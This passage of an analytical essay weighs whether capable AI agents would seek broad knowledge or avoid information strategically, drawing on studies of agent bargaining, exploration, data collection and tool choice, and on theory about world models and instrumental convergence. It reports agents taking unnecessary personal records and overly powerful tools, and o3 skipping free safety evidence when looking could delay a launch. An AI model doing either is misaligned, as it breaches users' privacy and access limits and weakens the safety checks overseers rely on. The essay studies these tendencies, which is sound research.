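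More information can also hurt a whole group of traders. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, Erdogan and colleagues told everyone either the exact values and costs or only how the traders ranked. With exact figures, sellers generally asked for more and buyers offered less, so many mutually beneficial trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64 percent of the possible gains with exact figures and 95 percent with only the rankings. Better bargainers might have the same problem, because each trader can still gain by holding out for a better price.

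A true commitment effect should persist in more capable agents. It might even grow, because it depends on a rival correctly predicting how an ignorant agent will behave. But a capable agent, like Beth, could often commit in advance instead of staying ignorant. Any habit of fairness would depend more on what developers reward than on capability.

### Agents that look too little

In the bargaining experiments, researchers decided what each agent would know. In other studies, the agents have more control over what they learn, and many of these studies find that the agents don't search enough.

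*Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in simulated environments with no task except to gather as much useful information as they could in up to 100 steps. Their exploration fell significantly short, which sometimes made later tasks harder. According to *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), insufficient exploration limits agents' knowledge of their surroundings more than poor memory does. The paper attributes the insufficient exploration to developers usually optimising agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible.

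Agents also stop learning about each other too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times in a row which of two other agents to give a job to, and one of the two was better. The agents usually settled on one within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

A short search can be sensible when gathering information takes a lot of resources, but *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) finds that agents handle this tradeoff badly even in simple settings, including agents trained with reinforcement learning. It proposes giving agents explicit estimates of how uncertain they are.

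### Agents that take more than they need

Agents with access to personal records often collect too much. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 ordinary office tasks in fields such as healthcare and finance. Each agent could complete every task without seeing unnecessary personal data. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request just those two fields or the patient's entire record, including a home address and national identity number.

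All ten agents took data they didn't need, in 7 to 52 percent of cases. Agents that completed more tasks tended to take more. The weakest, Llama-3.2-3B, completed 54 percent of tasks and took unnecessary data least often, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 86 percent and took it most often. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and took unnecessary data in only 21 percent of cases, so doing the job well doesn't require taking so much. When Zhang and colleagues told five of the agents to limit themselves, each took unnecessary data less often, but still more than half as often as before.

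Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30 percent of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes similar findings from the ToolPrivBench benchmark, where agents chose overly powerful tools more often after a temporary failure. A more powerful tool gives an agent wider access, though the agent may not read everything it can access.

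Convenience could explain both the short searches and the excess data. Exploring takes many steps, while asking for a whole record takes one and saves the agent from working out which fields it needs. If so, the excess data isn't evidence that these agents seek knowledge broadly. An agent that picked up a patient's address because it came with the laboratory results wasn't necessarily saving it for later decisions.

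### Has any model refused useful information for strategic reasons?

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. A model has to decide whether to launch a system, such as one for detecting fraud, and can first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a cancelled one earns nothing. In the main set of scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence 96 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72 percent, GPT-5.5 68 percent and o3 48 percent.

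The models' decisions to inspect didn't reflect the value of the evidence very accurately. If an undetected problem always makes the launch fail, and the model would cancel if it found one, inspecting saves 150 points whenever there is a problem. Inspecting is therefore worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10 percent and 105 points when it is 70 percent. But raising the stated chance from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points in any model.

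In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, Tafveez varied the cost of inspecting and what would follow from it.

| | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with no further duties | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Costs 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free, but creates a duty to fix problems | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Free, but creates that duty and may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

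All four models always looked when looking was free and had no further consequences. They mostly avoided evidence because of its price, which is an ordinary trade-off. o3 was the exception, refusing free evidence 60 percent of the time when looking could lead to delay or cancellation. This resembles strategic ignorance, because o3 seems to have avoided information to prevent what would happen once it knew. But the scenario's rules set that consequence, and o3 had no rival whose behaviour it could change by visibly not knowing.

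None of the models' explanations for skipping the evidence received the label "strategic ignorance". This is only weak evidence that strategic ignorance was absent, as Tafveez partly acknowledges. The labelling rules gave priority to "expected value" whenever an explanation compared costs and benefits, which would include an explanation from a model that had worked out that knowing would hurt it. A model's explanation may also leave out what drove its decision.

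No model in these studies clearly refused useful information to influence a rival, but none of the experiments gave a model the opportunity. Researchers could test this by having language models play both versions of Poulsen and Roos's game and checking whether they refuse to look only when the other player can see that choice.

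## Could many small exceptions add up to general restraint?

Even if capable AI agents did refuse information for strategic reasons, each refusal in the cases so far would cover very little. Beth avoids one number until she has made her own demand, and the small company leaves one report unread until it has bid. But many small gaps can add up to a large one, so such agents might not go on learning almost everything else. For example, only a few patents are likely to cause an engineer's company trouble, but some companies keep their engineers away from all of them.

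Whether narrow exceptions add up to general restraint depends on how much harm learning the facts they cover would do in total, and on how well the agent can recognise a harmful fact before learning it.

### A thousand facts

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an agent can learn 1,000 facts. It gains 1 from each of 980 of them and loses 15 from each of the other 20. If it learns everything, it gains 980 and loses 300, for a net gain of 680. If it learns nothing, it gets 0. Learning everything is therefore better than learning nothing, even if the agent can't tell the harmful facts from the useful ones.

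An agent that can partly tell harmful facts from useful ones does better. Suppose it has a screen, a rule or mechanism that blocks 90 percent of harmful facts and 5 percent of useful ones. The agent then learns 931 useful facts and 2 harmful ones, for a net value of 901. It misses only 67 facts, 49 of them useful.

This result changes if the harm is concentrated in one fact, as when 999 of the facts are worth 1 each and the last is worth −2,000.

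| | 20 facts cost 15 each | 1 fact costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Learn everything | 680 | −1,001 |
| Learn what passes the screen | 901 | about 749 |

Learning everything is now worse than learning nothing, but learning with the screen is still much better than either. The screen lets through 95 percent of the benefit and only 10 percent of the harm, so learning with it is worthwhile unless the total harm is more than 9.5 times the total benefit.

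The 749 is an average, however. Nine times out of ten the agent ends up with 949, and one time in ten it loses 1,051. An agent that couldn't survive such a loss, or that judged every option by its worst case, might still prefer to learn nothing.

### When would blanket caution win?

Blanket caution is the better policy if a harm is rare but large enough. If learning the one harmful fact meant a loss of 20,000, the agent would lose 1,051 on average by learning what passed the screen. Learning would be worthwhile only if the screen caught the harmful fact more than 95 percent of the time.

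A screen is also useless if harmful facts look just like useful ones. In the second example, a screen that blocked half of all facts at random would cut the expected loss from 1,001 to about 500, but the agent would do even better by learning nothing.

But an agent that can't recognise harmful facts may still know which facts it needs most. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 facts look worth 5 each and the other 900 look worth 0.5 each. Learning one of the 1,000 would do 2,000 in harm, and each is equally likely to be that one, so each carries an expected harm of 2. The agent should learn the 100 valuable facts, for an expected gain of about 300, and skip the other 900. A single harmful fact would make it give up nine-tenths of what it could have learned. It would study little beyond what its work required, rather than seeking knowledge broadly.

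An agent may also infer a harmful fact from harmless ones, and a screen that checks facts one at a time can't prevent this. Suppose the agent could work out the fact that would lose it 2,000 from any 100 of the 999 useful ones. It could safely learn only 99 and would have to give up the other 900. If it could work out the harmful fact only from any 10 of 50 facts about a rival's finances, it would have to give up just 41. The small company's problem was closer to this second case, because the clues to what the agency needed were in a few places, such as old contracts and job advertisements. An AI that can predict an equal rival's moves from general knowledge of how such systems reason is closer to the first case.

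Even then, blanket caution may not work against rivals, because an AI would struggle to prove that it knows nothing about a whole subject. If rivals still treat it as well informed, it will have given up useful knowledge and suffered the harm anyway.

### Building the screen

An agent needs knowledge to build a screen. In the second example, if the screen caught the harmful fact only half the time, learning would bring an expected loss of 51, so the agent would do better to learn nothing. If the screen caught it 90 percent of the time, learning would bring an expected gain of 749. The knowledge needed to improve the screen from 50 to 90 percent is therefore worth 749, about three-quarters as much as all the useful facts together.

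The agent would mainly have to find out who reacts to its knowledge, what they want, and how long the danger lasts. Some of this could also be harmful to know. But the agent can often judge a fact by its subject, source and date without learning the fact itself. For example, Beth knows that a piece of paper contains Adam's demand before she reads the number. Deliberate strategic ignorance generally works this way, because a party can't show others that it is avoiding something unless it knows what it is avoiding. Harms that an agent can't recognise are more likely to be accidents, or traps that a rival has disguised.

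The calculation also counts each useful fact only once, though one fact can serve many later decisions. A fruit grower who finds out which part of her orchard freezes first can use that knowledge every spring. If each useful fact in the second example helped with three decisions instead of one, the agent could learn everything without a screen and still come out 997 ahead. In many of the strategic cases, the harm happens only once, as when Beth loses by seeing Adam's demand in a single division of money. But some harms recur. An AI known for predicting its rivals could lose because of that reputation every time it played Chicken against one of them.

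Nobody knows what mixture of facts a real agent would face. Diffractor got promising results for updateless agents, but simply assumed that not too much of the information is harmful.

### Does wide competence require wide knowledge?

An agent that generally held back from learning would presumably become worse at its work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved one version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. In each state, each action the agent can take leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

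The agent receives goals that consist of a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. It counts as competent if its chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only how such an agent chooses can estimate each probability P with an error of at most

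√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is easiest to see with a robot and a door that sometimes sticks.

1. The observer wants to know how often the door opens when the robot pushes it.
2. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open on at most k of its next 100 pushes, or turn right and then have it open on more than k.
3. A competent robot will turn towards whichever result is clearly more likely.
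4. The observer repeats this for every k from 0 to 100 and notes where the robot switches from right to left. If it switches at around 30, the door opens about 30 percent of the time.

Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and δ is 10 percent. The error is then at most about 0.07 for an agent competent at goals of up to 101 steps, and about 0.02 for one competent at goals of up to 1,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that their estimates improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though it still failed completely at some of them.

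Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the possible error at 101 steps is nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore be competent at almost everything yet know nothing about a rare disaster, including the kind that would justify blanket caution.

The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and never chooses at random. It further assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of each action doesn't need a world model.

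*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of these assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state, as long as their chance of success is always more than half the best possible. An agent that only had to do half as well could toss a coin between left and right, and its choices would reveal nothing. But the goals still concern the true state of the environment, including parts the agent can't see. If they concerned only what it could observe, it might not need to know about the rest. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

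These theorems make broad knowledge necessary only for broad competence. A warehouse robot may need an accurate model of the warehouse, but it doesn't need to know French history. The theorems also don't show that an agent will look for knowledge, since its developers may have supplied that knowledge in training. They show that the agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

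The local exceptions are also consistent with the theorem. A world model describes how an environment responds to actions, and Beth can know very well how people like Adam behave without having seen what he is asking for today. The proof doesn't cover rivals that adapt to what the agent knows, because it requires fixed probabilities. Within its assumptions, though, the theorem rules out an agent that is good at many kinds of long task in an environment it has avoided learning about. An AI that avoided learning in general would have to give up much of that competence.

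### Price, modest goals and outside advice

The work of finding and processing facts may restrain an agent more than harmful facts do. In the first example, the 20 harmful facts subtract 300 in all from the agent's total. If finding and processing each fact subtracted 0.5, learning all 1,000 would subtract another 500. If it subtracted more than 1 per fact, none of the facts would be worth learning, even with a perfect screen.

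As AI systems become more capable, the energy and computing power they need to read a page can fall, whatever they want. They will also read and sort information faster, but the time this takes may still be a significant cost if they could have used it for something they want more. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say that a superintelligence will have low costs without assuming something about its desires. One that wanted only to calculate digits of pi, for example, might not want to spend even a second on anything else.

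Some goals need very little knowledge. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind or develop new technology would delay the milk. It might check which shops were open, but it would have no reason to study chemistry. Knowledge would be more useful to it if it had a new errand every day, or if it wanted to be as certain as possible that the milk would arrive.

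An agent's other values can also limit how it gathers information. Thorstad discusses computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads all of the biomedical literature, then gives every living person tumours to test its drugs faster. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would do this, it answered no and gave moral reasons. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do, but an agent that wants information needn't be willing to get it by any means.

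Reliable advice lets an agent put off learning something until it needs to know. Suppose it will need 100 of the 1,000 facts but can't predict which. Learning them all in advance would take 500 units of resources, at 0.5 each. Asking an adviser for the 100 it turns out to need would take only 200, even at 2 per question. But the agent has to know what to ask and whether the adviser is competent and honest, and the adviser can infer something about the agent's plans from each question. An agent with rivals might therefore prefer to spend the extra 300 to learn everything in advance.

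An agent that skips a fact because finding it would take too many resources has no objection to knowing it. It would learn more if searching became easier or if it took on a larger project. An agent practising strategic ignorance would refuse the same fact even if it took no effort to find.

### Do random goals favour knowledge at all?

Gallow's main argument challenges the general case for seeking knowledge, and it doesn't rely on any of the exceptions. It starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly drawn desires.

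1. Every complete way the world could turn out gets a number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent of each other. They all have the same average and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount.
2. Take any two acts. For every set of desires that favours the first, there is a mirror-image set that favours the second. Sia is therefore just as likely to prefer one as the other.
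3. With three or more acts, some can have a better chance of being the best. If the numbers come from a bell curve, acts with predictable results have an advantage, because an unpredictable act averages over many good and bad results and so is rarely the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts have chances of 38, 33 and 29 percent.
4. Cognitive enhancement seems, if anything, to make results less predictable, since Sia doesn't know what it would choose with a better mind. Gallow therefore finds no bias towards enhancement.

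Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, offered one a day. Today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait. But this bias differs from a bias towards survival or power. If Sia could get further choices only by playing Russian roulette, it might well play.

One reply is that Gallow's models leave out acts that put an agent in a better position later. Any two complete plans can be equally likely to beat each other even when nearly all the best plans begin with the same step.

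Suppose ten closed boxes hold ten different prizes, and Sia may open one. It can first read a list of what is in each box. Gallow's result implies that Sia is no more likely to prefer "read the list and take the teapot" to "open box 3 without reading" than the reverse. But if Sia reads the list, it can take whichever prize it wants most, whereas an unknown box is worth only the average of all ten. Suppose its desires are drawn from a bell curve, and it may care about whether it read the list as well as which prize it gets. By my calculation, reading the list first is then the better choice about 99 percent of the time.

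Reading the list helps Sia by making the result predictable, which counts in favour of reading it on Gallow's own argument. It doesn't add to Sia's choices, since Sia can open any of the ten boxes with or without the list. Sia may be unable to foresee what it would do with a better mind, but it can easily plan what to do with a list, so the argument against enhancement is weaker when applied to ordinary information.

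Tarsney, who wrote partly in answer to Gallow, also concludes that agents with random goals would tend to seek free information. That conclusion is less secure when getting information means giving up some prospects to gain others. Tarsney contrasts an agent that is happy with most outcomes, and mainly wants to avoid the few worst, with one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants the best chance of the few it likes. If nobody knows which kind an agent is, it may be impossible to say which of two options with such trade-offs it would probably choose.

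Gallow could also object that the ten boxes are one carefully chosen decision. Gallow sees no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, so the example can't show how often knowledge would be useful. That is fair, but random desires are an odd model of real agents too. Because the strengths of Sia's desires are independent, knowing how much it wants a world with 1,000 paperclips doesn't help predict how much it wants one with 1,001. Gallow also grants that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task. Its need for information would then depend on the task, and curing diseases takes far more knowledge than fetching milk.

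If Gallow is right, the weakness is in the instrumental convergence thesis itself. Some AIs would gather little information because little of it would serve their goals, even though they would gain nothing from ignorance. We couldn't infer from their behavior how an AI with a more demanding goal would act.
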